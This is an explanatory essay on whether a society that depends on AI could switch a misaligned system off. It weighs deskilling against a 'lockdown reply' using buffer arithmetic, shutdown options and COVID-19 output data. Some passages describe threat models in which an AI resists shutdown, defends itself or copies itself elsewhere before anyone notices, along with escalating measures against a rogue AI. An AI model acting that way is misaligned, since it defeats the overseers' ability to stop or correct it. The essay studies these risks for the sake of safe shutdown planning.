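# Shutting down AI: must people relearn lost skills, or only endure a temporary fall in output?

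## The two positions and what "shutting down AI" can mean

If an artificial intelligence (AI) system turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, the obvious remedy is to switch it off. Any important work that people have handed to the system then stops too, unless people or simpler machines take over at once. There are two views of how serious this disruption could become. The first is that a society that relies heavily on AI cannot switch it off, or cannot do so until people have relearned the work. The second is that people would not have to relearn anything first, but would have to put up with much lower production for a time, as many did during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

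A misaligned system can be good at its job and have no hostile intent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace dangerous behaviour to causes such as badly specified objectives and unexpected generalisation, where a system applies what it learned to situations that call for something different. Such a system may do its daily work very well for years, so people come to rely on it for good reasons.

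Stock ordering in a supermarket chain shows how the reliance builds up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) names logistics as one of the fields in which automated systems already make some of the choices. Suppose that clerks once decided every evening how much milk and bread each shop needed. Software begins to suggest quantities, and the clerks correct them. The suggestions prove better than the corrections, so managers let the software send the orders itself. This transfer of a decision from a person to a machine is delegation. Clerks retire, nobody trains new ones, and those who stay lose their feel for the work, which is deskilling. Meanwhile the chain sells half its warehouses, since accurate orders make large stocks unnecessary, and the dairies plan their production around the software's forecasts. The chain now depends on the software. If it stops, shelves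 empty, although the work was never beyond human ability, because the chain has lost staff as well as skill, along with the spare stocks that would have covered a few days of bad ordering.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models mathematically how a person's skill and tendency to delegate to AI change over time. Skill grows with practice and decays when the AI does the work. The tendency to delegate rises whenever AI-assisted work appears to turn out better than unaided work. If the amount of delegation is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If delegation responds to results, there are two stable end states, one of them with low skill, and a boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. A more capable AI can shift that boundary so that more starting points lead to low skill, while delegation appears beneficial for longer. The model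 covers one learner and leaves out the sold warehouses, but it shows how a series of sensible choices can lead to unintended dependence.

Most published argument about shutdown concerns the possibility that the AI might resist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the claim that it is hard to design competent agents that will shut down on request when their actions would lead to catastrophe, and finds that the existing arguments for it need substantial further assumptions and evidence. *Can we just pull the plug?* (If Anyone Builds It), from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives two other reasons to doubt that AI would be shut down. Companies do not like to give up revenue, and a clever enough AI could copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed. These obstacles are separate from society's dependence on AI, since switching off even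 a perfectly obedient system could be ruinous. The question about relearning assumes that AI can be shut down and that somebody is ready to do it.

### The claim that dependence makes shutdown impossible

The worry appears in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which imagines a country whose people destroyed their machines because they feared being ruled by them. The scholar who persuades them to do it concedes that people stripped of every tool, and of the knowledge to make new ones, would die out within weeks. The scholar therefore recommends giving up only the machines the Erewhonians can spare. After much argument, they scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years and keep the rest.

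The best-known modern wording of the idea that people could become unable to turn machines off comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy (2000), in the Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, reproduced the passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was quoting Kaczynski. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, thought Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. In Kaczynski's account, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without any deliberate handover or seizure of power. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for humans to make intelligently. At that stage people cannot turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

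Kaczynski concludes from the system's complexity that shutting down the machines would be suicide, but he does not ask how much of the system people need in order to survive. Even if no human could run the system the machines have built up, people might still be able to run a simpler and much poorer one, well enough to stay alive.

Dependence has since become part of a longer list of obstacles to shutting down AI. British Foreign Office officials have asked AI specialists, if an AI gets too dangerous, "can we just unplug it?" Six properties can stand in the way. A system may gain power too fast for anyone to react, or its gains and harmful ends may go unnoticed. It may have so many backups that it has no single point of failure. It may be able to defend itself, or to copy itself and spread. The sixth property is dependence, which means that other valuable things rely on the system and removing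 it would damage them, as with a bank that is "too big to fail". This damage makes unplugging less attractive and gives the people it would hurt a reason to oppose it, so it is unclear who the "we" in the officials' question would be. Unlike self-defence and copying, dependence requires no special ability from the AI, since people can create it themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that there can be strong pressure to keep a system running even when it is technically possible to stop it, so it is worth asking whether delegation stays reversible in practice.

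Kulveit and colleagues describe dependence as a society-wide process. They argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not function without human work and thought. As AI replaces both, that reason to serve people weakens. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not. Workers and employers also stop paying for training once they expect machines to take over a task, so the skill becomes scarcer before the machines arrive. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A society could therefore run short of people able to do a job that AI had taken over only recently. The process ends, in their view, in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, in which even basic sustenance may become unfeasible. However, the danger they describe comes from leaving AI on, not from turning it off. They also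 judged in January 2025 that individual humans still guided most economic activity.

The boldest recent version of the claim that people must relearn lost skills is in *The enrichment paradox* (2026). In its model, skill regrows orders of magnitude more slowly than it disappears, so a society that delegates to AI for a decade needs centuries of AI-free practice to recover. This result is derived from equations rather than observations of any society, and it depends on how slowly the modellers let skill return. If it were correct, it would also rule out relearning first and switching AI off afterwards, since nobody can wait centuries to stop a dangerous machine. The outcome of a shutdown would then depend on what people could do without relearning.

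### The lockdown reply

The reply to all this denies that people must match the AI before they can do without it. They need only keep themselves alive and their essential equipment intact while production is low. In its strongest form the lockdown reply has four premises:

1. Societies can survive a large temporary fall in output.
2. Switching off AI would cause a fall of that order, and not a far larger one.
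3. In every vital function, meaning a service whose lapse causes irreversible harm within hours, days or weeks, people could supply the minimum service from the start. The minimum service is the share of normal service below which deaths or ruined equipment begin.
4. The fall would end, or settle at a level people can bear, and they would accept it until then.

If all four hold, a society can switch its AI off without anyone first relearning the AI's work.

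This argument is a reconstruction, since its parts are in print but no published work appears to combine them. The most similar proposal comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, whose essay *d/acc* (2025) favours speeding up the technologies that help people defend themselves. Buterin wants the world to have a "soft pause" button for computing hardware. As Windows Central quotes it, the button would cut the computing power available worldwide by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years, to give humanity time to prepare. A cut that deep would stop most AI services and much other computing. The proposal makes sense only if people can survive a very large temporary loss, so it depends on premises 1 and 4. Whether they could keep the water running during the pause is a separate question.

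*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) also touches on this question in discussing whether to give an AI the goal of being turned off, as a safeguard that takes effect if the system becomes more capable than its makers expected. One worry is that people might become "extremely (possibly even existentially) dependent" on such an AI before it shuts itself down. Conitzer says they could perhaps return to earlier, slightly less capable systems if the damage from the shutdown is not too immediate, a condition close to premise 3. But Conitzer adds that if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, let the AI shut itself down, the older systems might now be able to do the same.

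People in online discussions have also made the comparison with COVID-19 lockdowns, but to argue for halting the development of more advanced AI until researchers understand it better. Such a halt would leave existing services in place, so it would not show whether people could live without them.

Simple arithmetic supports the premises about total output. If AI had doubled a country's production, losing half of it would return the country to its earlier output, which people lived on. But the earlier economy also had staff, stocks and working habits that the country may no longer have. The supermarket chain cannot immediately return to the clerks' way of ordering if it has neither the clerks nor the warehouses. A country that loses its AI may therefore produce less than it did before AI, at least at first.

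Premise 3 differs because it concerns each vital function separately, and a figure for total output can hide a shortfall in one of them. An economy could lose half its output with few deaths if the loss fell on advertising, entertainment and new cars, while a one percent loss could kill many people if it all fell on water treatment. The words "from the start" also matter. Suppose people needed six weeks of training to reach the minimum service in some function, but the buffer (stocks or slack that cover a shortfall for a time) lasted only two. The harm would continue for the remaining four weeks, and the demand that people relearn the work before the shutdown would be justified for that function.

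A defender of the lockdown reply therefore has to show that every vital function stays above its minimum, since a single exception would refute the reply. A critic who claims an exception must name the function and show that neither human work nor stocks could keep it above that minimum. Butler's scholar and Kaczynski never attempted this for any particular service.

Premise 4 adds the questions of how long a shutdown would last and whether it would be politically acceptable. People expected lockdowns to end, but a misaligned AI would have to stay off until somebody built a trustworthy replacement, and nobody could promise when that would be. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* points out that a lockdown severe enough to stamp out COVID-19 in early 2020 would have been criticized as excessive.

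### What each kind of shutdown takes away

"Shutting down AI" can refer to several acts with very different consequences. The mildest is a ban on advanced AI research and development. If Anyone Builds It's *Can a technology really be stopped?* defends such a ban and notes that it need not take away today's chatbots or self-driving cars. People would forgo only future services. The question of relearning arises when somebody turns off a system already doing work.

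| What people switch off | What they lose | What they still have |
|---|---|---|
| One AI model | The services that run on that model | Rival and older models, ordinary software |
| All advanced models | Every service that needs such a model | Ordinary software, networks, power |
| Whole data centres | AI, plus the websites, records and business software in the same buildings | Local computers, networks, power |
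| Network links | Also online payments, remote control and much communication | Local computers, power |
| Grid power across a region | Nearly everything electrical, once batteries and fuel run out | Generators for a time, hand tools, paper |

Turning off even one AI model can take many steps. Second Thoughts considered the case of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Engineers would have had to stop ChatGPT and several interfaces for outside programmers, in data centres around the world, as well as the copies that Microsoft ran. The loss to users could be small, because a rival or an older, weaker model could take over much of the work, but it would be large if most of the economy relied on the same model. Second Thoughts compares the effect of shutting down an AI built deeply into the world economy to that of shutting off the Internet.

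The clearest test of whether people must relearn lost skills is a shutdown of all advanced models that leaves ordinary computers running. People would have no similar AI to fall back on, so they would have to do the work with the tools they had before, such as spreadsheets, telephones and control-room screens. Anything they failed to do would be due to the loss of AI rather than a loss of electricity.

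The broader measures also shut down things that have nothing to do with AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges six possible responses to an out-of-control system in the United States in order of escalation. They are monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network, shutdown of the model, shutdown of the facility, compelled disconnection from the network, and cutting the facility's electricity. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive measure. In the paper's example, the rogue system runs on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, which many firms share, so cutting power to the building could also stop the computers of uninvolved tenants. Blacking out a region would do far more damage than disconnecting one building from the grid.

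Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers more drastic options for governments facing a dangerous AI that has already spread around the world. These include a global Internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can wreck electronics over a wide area. People could reverse an Internet shutdown by reconnecting the cables, but after a pulse they would have to repair or replace equipment before they could use it again, even if they had kept their skills.

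How broad a shutdown has to be depends on how much control people have lost. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, though still possible, perhaps with great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. The lockdown reply matters most in the bounded case, where a drastic remedy can still work but narrow measures are likely to fail. If copies of the AI run on machines its developer does not control, turning off the developer's own copy is not enough, and the authorities have to shut down data centres or network links. Each broader measure takes away more of the ordinary computing people would need to do the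 AI's work themselves, so premises 2 and 3 can hold for the shutdown of a single model and fail for the shutdown needed to stop a spreading AI.

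## Matching AI, regaining old skills and keeping a minimum service

People who disagree about whether a society could do without its AI often have different standards of success in mind. The most demanding is matching the AI, which means working as fast and as well as it did. Regaining the old level, from before people handed the work over, is usually easier. The lockdown reply requires only that people keep a minimum service in every vital function.

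Much of the case against shutdown relies on a higher standard than keeping a minimum service. Kaczynski's argument is about matching the machines, while *The enrichment paradox* describes the centuries of practice a society would need to regain its former skill.

In the supermarket example, with invented figures, the software keeps 98 of every 100 products in stock, and the clerks it replaced kept 90. After a shutdown, inexperienced staff with spreadsheets and telephones manage 55. If customers need only 40 to feed themselves properly, nobody goes hungry, although the new staff do far worse than the software or the old clerks.

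Something similar happened in British air traffic control on 28 August 2023, although the failed system was ordinary software. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris, whose route included two places with the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and one in France. The software that prepares flight plans for controllers could not process the route and shut itself down as a precaution. The backup ran the same software and shut down too, so both were off within about 20 seconds.

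Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. They could process about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 for the software at busy times. NATS, the company that runs the system, estimated that it would need about 200 more staff to process even 80 percent of the software's volume by hand. It capped flights at 360 an hour and within two hours lowered the cap to 30. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, often for several days, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million, but nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of it.

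It could do so because staff held flights on the ground and concentrated on aircraft already in the air. Hospitals can similarly postpone routine operations, but people cannot go long without drinking water. The case shows that a service can be safe at a small fraction of its normal output, but because the restrictions ended the same evening, it does not show that people could keep the service at that level for months.

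The minimum people need can be higher than what they produced before AI. Suppose human-run farms in a region used to feed one million people, and AI-run farms now feed a population that has grown to two million. If people need at least 70 percent of today's food to stay healthy, farmers who had recovered all their old skills would still supply only 50 percent. The region would also need imports, large stocks or simpler machines. The fact that people once lived without AI is therefore not enough to defend the lockdown reply, because there may now be more people, with different needs.

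### A test for each function

Three quantities decide whether people can keep a function going safely. Let m be the minimum service and h(t) the human-only output on day t, meaning what people can produce with the AI off. Both are shares of normal service before the shutdown, so 0.6 means 60 percent. Let B be the buffer, in days of normal service. On any day when h(t) is below m, people have to take the difference from the buffer. They avoid irreversible harm as long as the total they have taken never exceeds B:

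max(0, m − h(1)) + max(0, m − h(2)) + … + max(0, m − h(T)) ≤ B, for every day T

The "max" counts any day with output above the minimum as zero. This makes the test slightly strict, because people could refill their stocks on such days.

Often h(t) will start low and rise as people relearn the work. If it rises in a straight line from h0 at the start to m after R days, the daily shortfall shrinks steadily from m − h0 to nothing. On a graph the shortfall forms a triangle, so the total is:

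(m − h0) × R / 2

R depends partly on whether people are learning a skill for the first time or relearning one they used to have, which is faster. It also depends on hiring, equipment and how much time experienced people have to teach.

The usable buffer can be smaller than the total stock. NATS's system held flight data for the next four hours, which controllers could still use after the software failed. But the data went out of date as aircraft changed speed and route. NATS judged that after about two hours there would be too many changes for staff to enter by hand, however much data the system had stored. B should therefore exclude stock that people cannot use, such as food that will spoil before it is needed and fuel that nobody can deliver.

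### Three illustrative cases

The figures in these cases are illustrative and do not describe any real service.

Suppose first that the minimum is 0.6 and that people's output rises steadily from 0.3 to that level over 60 days. The shortfall is 0.3 × 60 / 2, or 9 days of normal service. A nine-day buffer would cover it, so people could relearn the work after the shutdown. With a five-day buffer, stocks would run out on day 20, when output had reached 0.4, and the harm would continue for the other 40 days. People could prevent this by storing another four days of supplies before the shutdown, without relearning the work first.

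The size of the buffer people need is sensitive to the other figures:

| Change to the example | Buffer needed (days of normal service) |
|---|---|
| No change | 9 |
| Output rises twice as fast | 4.5 |
| People start at 0.45, and output rises at the original speed | 2.25 |
| The minimum is 0.7, and output rises at the original speed | 16 |
| Output stays at 0.3 for 20 days before it starts to rise | 15 |

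Halving the initial gap cuts the buffer by three quarters, because the shortfall is both smaller and shorter, while doubling the speed of relearning only halves it. If output starts at h0 and rises by a fixed amount g each day until it reaches the minimum m, the total shortfall is (m − h0)² / 2g, which grows with the square of the gap. A modest amount of practice before the shutdown can therefore greatly reduce the stock needed. A middle option between relearning everything first and relearning nothing is to keep up enough skill that people start fairly close to the minimum.

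Now suppose that people start at 0.7 and the minimum is still 0.6. Output is down 30 percent, but there is never a shortfall. People need neither a buffer nor any relearning to survive, even if output never rises again. They may badly want the lost 30 percent back, but they can take as long as they like to recover it. The lockdown reply is about this situation.

In the last case the buffer is close to zero, because people cannot store services such as guiding an aircraft in flight or ventilating a patient. If people start at 0.3 and the minimum is 0.6, harm begins almost immediately, and even a training course that would bring them up to 0.6 within a week would finish too late. Human-only output has to reach the minimum at the moment of the shutdown, so people must have kept the skill or regained it beforehand, unless a fallback, such as a simpler control system, can take over at once.

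So people have to relearn a function's work before the shutdown only if their output would start below the minimum, the shortfall while they regained their skills would exceed the buffer, and nothing else could fill the gap.

### Comparison with continuity planning

Organisations that prepare for fires, cyberattacks and power cuts already use similar ideas. The University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary gives the definitions in ISO 22301, the international standard for such planning, and a related standard. The "maximum tolerable period of disruption" is how long an organisation can go without a service before the effects become unacceptable. The "recovery time objective" is its target time for resuming the service at a stated minimum capacity, which must fall within the tolerable period. The "minimum business continuity objective" is the lowest level of service it can accept during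 the disruption. This is the nearest equivalent of m, while the recovery time corresponds to R and the tolerable period to the time before the buffer runs out.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a similar pair of time limits for government computer systems. Its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) says that a system's recovery time must normally be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime of the work it supports, because staff still have to process the backlog once the system is running. Similarly, after an AI shutdown, a pharmacy that got back to its minimum service on day 10 would also have ten days of late prescriptions to deal with. For the US government's essential functions, the tolerable downtime is 12 hours or less, which leaves almost no time for relearning.

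Judging a shutdown by a time limit alone can make it look more dangerous than it is. In the 60-day example, people produce half of the minimum from the start and more every day after that, so a nine-day buffer lasts until they reach the minimum. If they produced nothing, they would use 0.6 of a day's normal service each day, and the same buffer would last 15 days. A planner who took 15 days as the tolerable period would wrongly conclude that a 60-day recovery was far too slow. A claim such as "we could not last two weeks without AI" may be true only if all work stops.

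Continuity planners also treat a wider range of outcomes as unacceptable. In an invented example from NIST, an office can stop answering inquiries for 36 hours before it has more than 500 customer complaints, and can delay a report for 30 hours before the media take notice. Managers have good reasons to avoid both, but neither does irreversible harm. A company's own limit on an outage may therefore be much shorter than the time its customers could manage without the service.

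In other ways, continuity plans are too optimistic for an AI shutdown. Planners usually expect to restore the original system, perhaps from a backup, but a backup of a misaligned AI is also misaligned. NIST describes plans for moving essential work to another site for up to 30 days before the organisation returns to normal. After an AI shutdown, people and simpler machines might have to do the work for much longer.

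NIST advises planners to weigh the cost of an outage against the cost of faster recovery, and the air traffic reviewers reasoned similarly. NATS put the cost of the 200 extra staff at £10.75 million a year and warned that so much manual entry would cause more errors. The reviewers accepted that neither safety nor cost justified the extra staff. That judgement is sensible for a fault that engineers can repair in a day. But an organisation that plans for its own short outages has little reason to pay to prepare for one that lasts months and affects all its suppliers at once. A continuity plan is therefore weak evidence that a function could survive the loss of AI.

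### What the test can miss

The minimum tends to rise with time. *Minimum water quantity needed for domestic uses*, a World Health Organization guide for emergencies, gives 7 litres per person a day as a survival allowance, which people can live on for only a few days. For a few months they need 15 to 20 litres, because they also have to wash themselves and their clothes. If normal use were 100 litres, m would rise from 0.07 to at least 0.15. A constant supply of 10 litres would therefore be enough for only the first few days. British water companies work on a similar basis. They must provide at least 10 litres per person a day when the piped supply fails, according to *Planned interruptions*, from the water regulator Ofwat. Anglian Water promises at least 20 litres if the problem lasts more than 120 hours, in *Alternative water supplies*. For a long shutdown, the test therefore needs a minimum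 that changes with time, m(t), instead of a fixed m.

More services also become vital as a shutdown goes on. *Freedom of Association*, from the International Labour Office (ILO), sets out when governments may restrict strikes to protect life, safety or health. It lists electricity, water supply, hospitals and air traffic control as essential. Refuse collection is not on the list, but may become essential if a strike lasts long enough to endanger health. Leaving out food supply and fuel distribution, as the list also does, may be reasonable for most strikes, but in a shutdown that lasted months, people would die without food deliveries.

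Even for water, the minimum is uncertain. The UK Health Security Agency's *Minimum water requirements* looked for evidence on how much people need over seven days in a national power cut or disaster. Its reviewers screened 5,118 articles and found four relevant reviews, none of which had found a study of the minimum intake needed to prevent deaths. The usual figure of 15 to 20 litres for all purposes rests on weak evidence. Estimates for more complicated services, such as hospital care, are likely to be rougher still. Such errors matter because raising the minimum from 0.6 to 0.7 in the example increased the necessary buffer from 9 days to 16. It would be prudent to test each function with a range of minimums and rely on the highest plausible one.

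Someone would also have to decide the minimum levels of service. In Britain, the *Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023* allowed the government to set minimum levels for key services during strikes, with parliament's approval. Personnel Today reported that train operators had to run 40 percent of their normal timetable, while border security had to be as effective as on any other day. Fire services had to keep 73 percent of their fire engines and other vehicles available, according to the UK government's *Minimum service levels for fire and rescue services*. The Employment Rights Act 2025 then repealed the scheme. These levels were compromises between the right to strike and the public's need for services, not estimates of where irreversible harm begins. Still, a government that published minimums for an AI shutdown could expect a similar dispute, because companies that stood to lose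 money would have reason to argue for higher minimums than people who wanted the AI off.

Recovery may not follow a straight line. Engineers draw "resilience curves" to show how a service falls and recovers after a disruption. The first version, from 2003, was a triangle like the one in the formula above, with a sudden loss and a steady recovery. *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) reviewed 273 publications and found a wider range of shapes. A service may keep getting worse before it improves, stay low before it recovers, or never return to normal. Suppose that output in the 60-day example rises as before but stops at 0.5. The nine-day buffer then runs out on day 50. A larger buffer would only delay the harm, because people would still be short by a tenth of normal service every day.

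Poulin and Kane distinguish between how much of a system is working, how much service it provides and how good that service is. Inexperienced operators might keep a waterworks pumping at its normal rate but supply water that is unsafe to drink. For the test, h(t) should therefore count only service that is good enough to use.

An average can meet the minimum even when some people get nothing. If 95 percent of a population received 10 litres of water a day and 5 percent received none, the average would be 9.5 litres, comfortably above WHO's survival allowance. Some people also need much more than others. WHO allows 40 to 60 litres a day for each inpatient at a health centre, and the UK government's *Water supply interruptions or outages* advises anyone who relies on a medical device that uses water to make a plan with their care team. The solution is to run the test separately for groups with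 different needs or different access to the service.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, is even less informative, because it counts each function at its market price. Tap water is cheap, so losing it would directly reduce GDP very little. The tests for separate functions also depend on each other, because a hospital without water can treat fewer patients.

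## What the COVID-19 lockdowns do and do not show

In spring 2020, governments in much of the world ordered people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19, and production fell at a nearly unprecedented speed. The lockdown reply takes its name from this episode. The lockdowns are good evidence for its first premise, that societies can survive a large temporary fall in output. They are much weaker evidence for its third premise, that people could keep every vital function above its minimum, because governments deliberately left those functions running.

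### How far output fell, and for how long

The best-known figures are hard to compare because each country's statisticians measured the fall differently. In the UK, where the Office for National Statistics publishes monthly figures, GDP fell by 5.8 percent in March 2020 and by another 20.4 percent in April, which left the economy 25.1 percent smaller than in February (ONS 2020). According to revised figures, GDP in April to June was 20.3 percent lower than in the previous quarter (ONS 2023).

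The American figure for the same quarter looks much worse, but the 31.4 percent fall reported by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2020) is an annual rate. It is the loss that would result if output kept shrinking at the same pace for a year. Within the quarter, output fell by 1 − 0.686^(1/4), or about 9 percent. India compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. On that basis, the National Statistical Office's *Estimates of Gross Domestic Product for the First Quarter (April-June) of 2021-22* (2021) puts the fall in April to June 2020 at 24.4 percent.

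The table sets each country's lowest quarter against its level before the pandemic, which for India is the same quarter of 2019.

| Country | Lowest quarter | Output back above the old level | Change over a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 22 percent lower | October to December 2021 | Down 10.4 percent in 2020 |
| US | 10 percent lower | By April to June 2021 | Down 2.2 percent in 2020 |
| India | 24 percent lower | July to September 2021 | Down 6.6 percent in the year to March 2021 |

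The US recovered first. By the second quarter of 2021, its output was 0.8 percent above the level of late 2019, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Second Quarter 2021 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update* (2021). India's output had fallen by 24.4 percent, so it had to grow by 32 percent to return to its earlier level. In April to June 2021, during a second wave of infections, it was 20.1 percent higher than a year earlier but still 9 percent below its 2019 level. One quarter later it was 0.3 percent above the 2019 level, according to FICCI's *Fact Sheet* (2021). The annual figure for India, from the National Statistical Office's *Second Advance Estimates of National Income, 2021-22* (2022), may change because India's statistics ministry has since changed its methods. The ministry expected to publish recalculated figures for earlier years by December 2026 (MoSPI, 2026).

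The deepest part of the fall was short. British output grew by 16.8 percent in July to September 2020, taking it from 22 percent below its old level to about 9 percent below. Recovering the rest took more than a year. So the lockdowns support premise 1 for a loss of up to a quarter of output that lasts a few months, followed by a smaller loss for a year or so. None of the three countries came close to losing half its output, and Buterin's proposed pause in computing could be a much bigger shock than anything in the table.

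India's experience is in one way the most useful, because India was much poorer than the other two and its households had less to give up. Household spending was 26 percent lower than a year before. Indian society kept functioning, but national totals cannot show how many families went short of food.

### Why people could live with it

The losses fell mostly on things people could go without for a while. In India, construction shrank by 49.5 percent and the group of industries that includes trade, hotels and transport by 48.1 percent, while farm output rose by 3.5 percent. The choice of what to keep running was clearest on the railways, where passenger traffic fell by 99.5 percent and freight by only 26.5 percent on the same tracks. In Britain, construction fell by 43.6 percent between February and April and farming by 5.6 percent. ONS found that the output of basic pharmaceuticals rose by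 15.4 percent in the three months to April, while car plants were standing idle.

In India, the output of electricity, gas and water together fell by 9.9 percent. Closed factories and offices needed less power, so the fall does not indicate a shortage. An AI shutdown might not reduce demand in this way. If the software that balances a power grid went off while factories, offices and homes carried on as usual, people would have to supply nearly the normal amount of electricity with less help.

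On 19 March 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first issued a list that officials could consult when deciding who should keep working. Its early purpose, according to CISA's *Guidance on the Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce* (2020), was to help essential workers get into their workplaces during restrictions. The list was not binding, and Krebs (2020), in *Advisory Memorandum on Identification of Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers During COVID-19 Response*, told state and local officials to add or remove categories as they saw fit.

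CISA deliberately made the list very broad. Besides doctors, farmers and the staff of regional grid operators, it covers hospital laundries, crematoria, pet-food suppliers and gun shops. The LMI Institute's *Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers* put the number of people in the listed occupations and industries at more than 104 million, or 71 percent of the US workforce. Brookings' *To protect frontline workers during and after COVID-19, we must define* arrived at 90 million, which would be about 61 percent of the same workforce. Econofact's *Essential and Frontline Workers in the COVID-19 Crisis (Updated)* used a list that also included education and arrived at 82 percent. The essential workers on that list earned almost the same on average as all workers, $27.03 an hour against $27.05, so the label did little to distinguish them from the workforce as a whole.

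These estimates include people who could work from home and people whose firms had little for them to do, so the share who actually kept going to work was smaller. Even so, exempting between 60 and 80 percent of workers does not test how few could keep a country alive. The CISA list shows how many jobs officials thought might matter when they had no time to look closely. A planner who lists only doctors and nurses will miss the laundry workers, and a hospital cannot run for long without clean sheets.

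A few jobs needed more than an exemption from lockdown, because the people who did them were so hard to replace. Running a power grid takes a small number of specially trained operators, and a single outbreak in a control room could have left nobody qualified to take the next shift. In spring 2020, the New York Independent System Operator, which runs that state's grid, had 37 volunteers, both operators and support staff, live on site at its two control centres. Housing staff on site protects a skill they already have. After an AI shutdown, it would help only if some of them knew how to run the grid without the AI.

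Governments also replaced much of the income that people lost. Under Britain's furlough scheme, the state paid most of the wages of employees whom firms had sent home. The scheme covered 7.5 million jobs in its early weeks, according to the Resolution Foundation's *The economic effects of coronavirus in the UK*. Unemployment stayed at 3.9 percent in April, when output fell by a fifth, although BNP Paribas noted that payrolls had dropped by 600,000 between March and May. The US government sent payments to households, raised unemployment benefits and lent money to businesses. Americans saved 15.3 percent of their disposable income in 2020, up from 7.3 percent in 2019, according to BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024). Households as a whole therefore had more money than they could or wanted to spend, though some families had nothing left over.

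Income support worked during the lockdowns because people could still buy essentials. A government can replace a baker's wages, but if the bakery has stopped and no other can replace it, the money only lets people bid more for the remaining bread. If an AI shutdown cut food production, rationing might therefore help more than cheques. Income support also depends on working computer systems. American banks processed applications for the business loans, and governments everywhere relied on computer records to know whom to pay. A shutdown of one AI model would probably leave these systems working, but a shutdown of data centres or network links could stop them when people needed them most.

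### Orders, fear and the virus

Much of the fall in output came from people's own caution rather than government orders, so the whole fall does not show how much output a society will give up when its government asks. The British totals cannot separate the two causes. Output fell by 5.8 percent in March, when, as the Resolution Foundation pointed out, only seven working days were under lockdown. If output had stayed at its February level until the lockdown and then dropped at once to its April level, March would have been about 8 percent down (7 days out of 22, times 25.1 percent), more than the actual fall. The March figure therefore does not show that people stopped spending before the lockdown.

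Better evidence comes from places where the orders differed but the danger was similar. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, a 2021 paper by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, used mobile-phone records of visits to more than two million American businesses. It compared businesses in the same commuting area but on opposite sides of a state or county border, where one side had ordered shops to close and the other had not. Visits fell by about 60 percent overall, and legal restrictions accounted for only about 7 percentage points of that. People began to stay away before the orders came, stayed away more where reported deaths were higher, and moved from crowded shops to quieter ones. The orders did clearly shift customers from restaurants to grocers.

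*Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, by Andersen and colleagues, reports a similar result. It compares bank customers in Denmark, which closed much of its economy, with those in Sweden, which mostly did not. Spending fell by about 25 percent in Sweden and 29 percent in Denmark. Both studies cover the first weeks of the pandemic and measure spending or shop visits, so they provide little evidence about factories that closed by order. They also cannot show what people would have done if no government anywhere had warned of the danger.

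A large part of the economic loss during the lockdowns came from fear of infection, which an AI shutdown would not cause, so the restrictions alone caused a smaller loss than the headline figures suggest. People who stayed at home out of fear were not making the kind of sacrifice for the common good that a long AI shutdown would require. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a similar loss when they saw no danger to themselves. Whether they would accept it also depends on how long the loss lasts.

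### Harm in a function that stayed open

Health care was on every list of essential work, and its output still fell. In Britain it was 11.4 percent lower in the three months to April 2020, which ONS attributed to fewer planned operations and fewer visits to accident and emergency departments. Hospitals had postponed the operations, but emergency departments stayed open, so visits must have fallen because patients stayed away and because fewer accidents happened while people were at home.

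Some of this harm was irreversible. A 2020 study in *The Lancet Oncology* by Maringe and colleagues modelled a year of late diagnoses among people with cancer symptoms in England. It estimated between 3,291 and 3,621 additional deaths within five years from breast, bowel, lung and oesophageal cancer. These were projections, and services recovered unevenly afterwards. But they show how a delay that looks harmless at first can kill people years later, after GDP has recovered. A health service can provide the minimum level of emergency care and still diagnose too few people in time.

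It is hard to say how much of the lost care lockdown caused. Rappler reported that the National Health Service cut routine treatment to concentrate on COVID-19 patients and keep the disease from spreading inside hospitals. Both reasons would have existed without a stay-at-home order. After an AI shutdown, hospitals would not have to make room for a wave of infectious patients, but they might have lost the software that reads scans, books appointments or checks prescriptions, and patients could miss diagnoses as a result.

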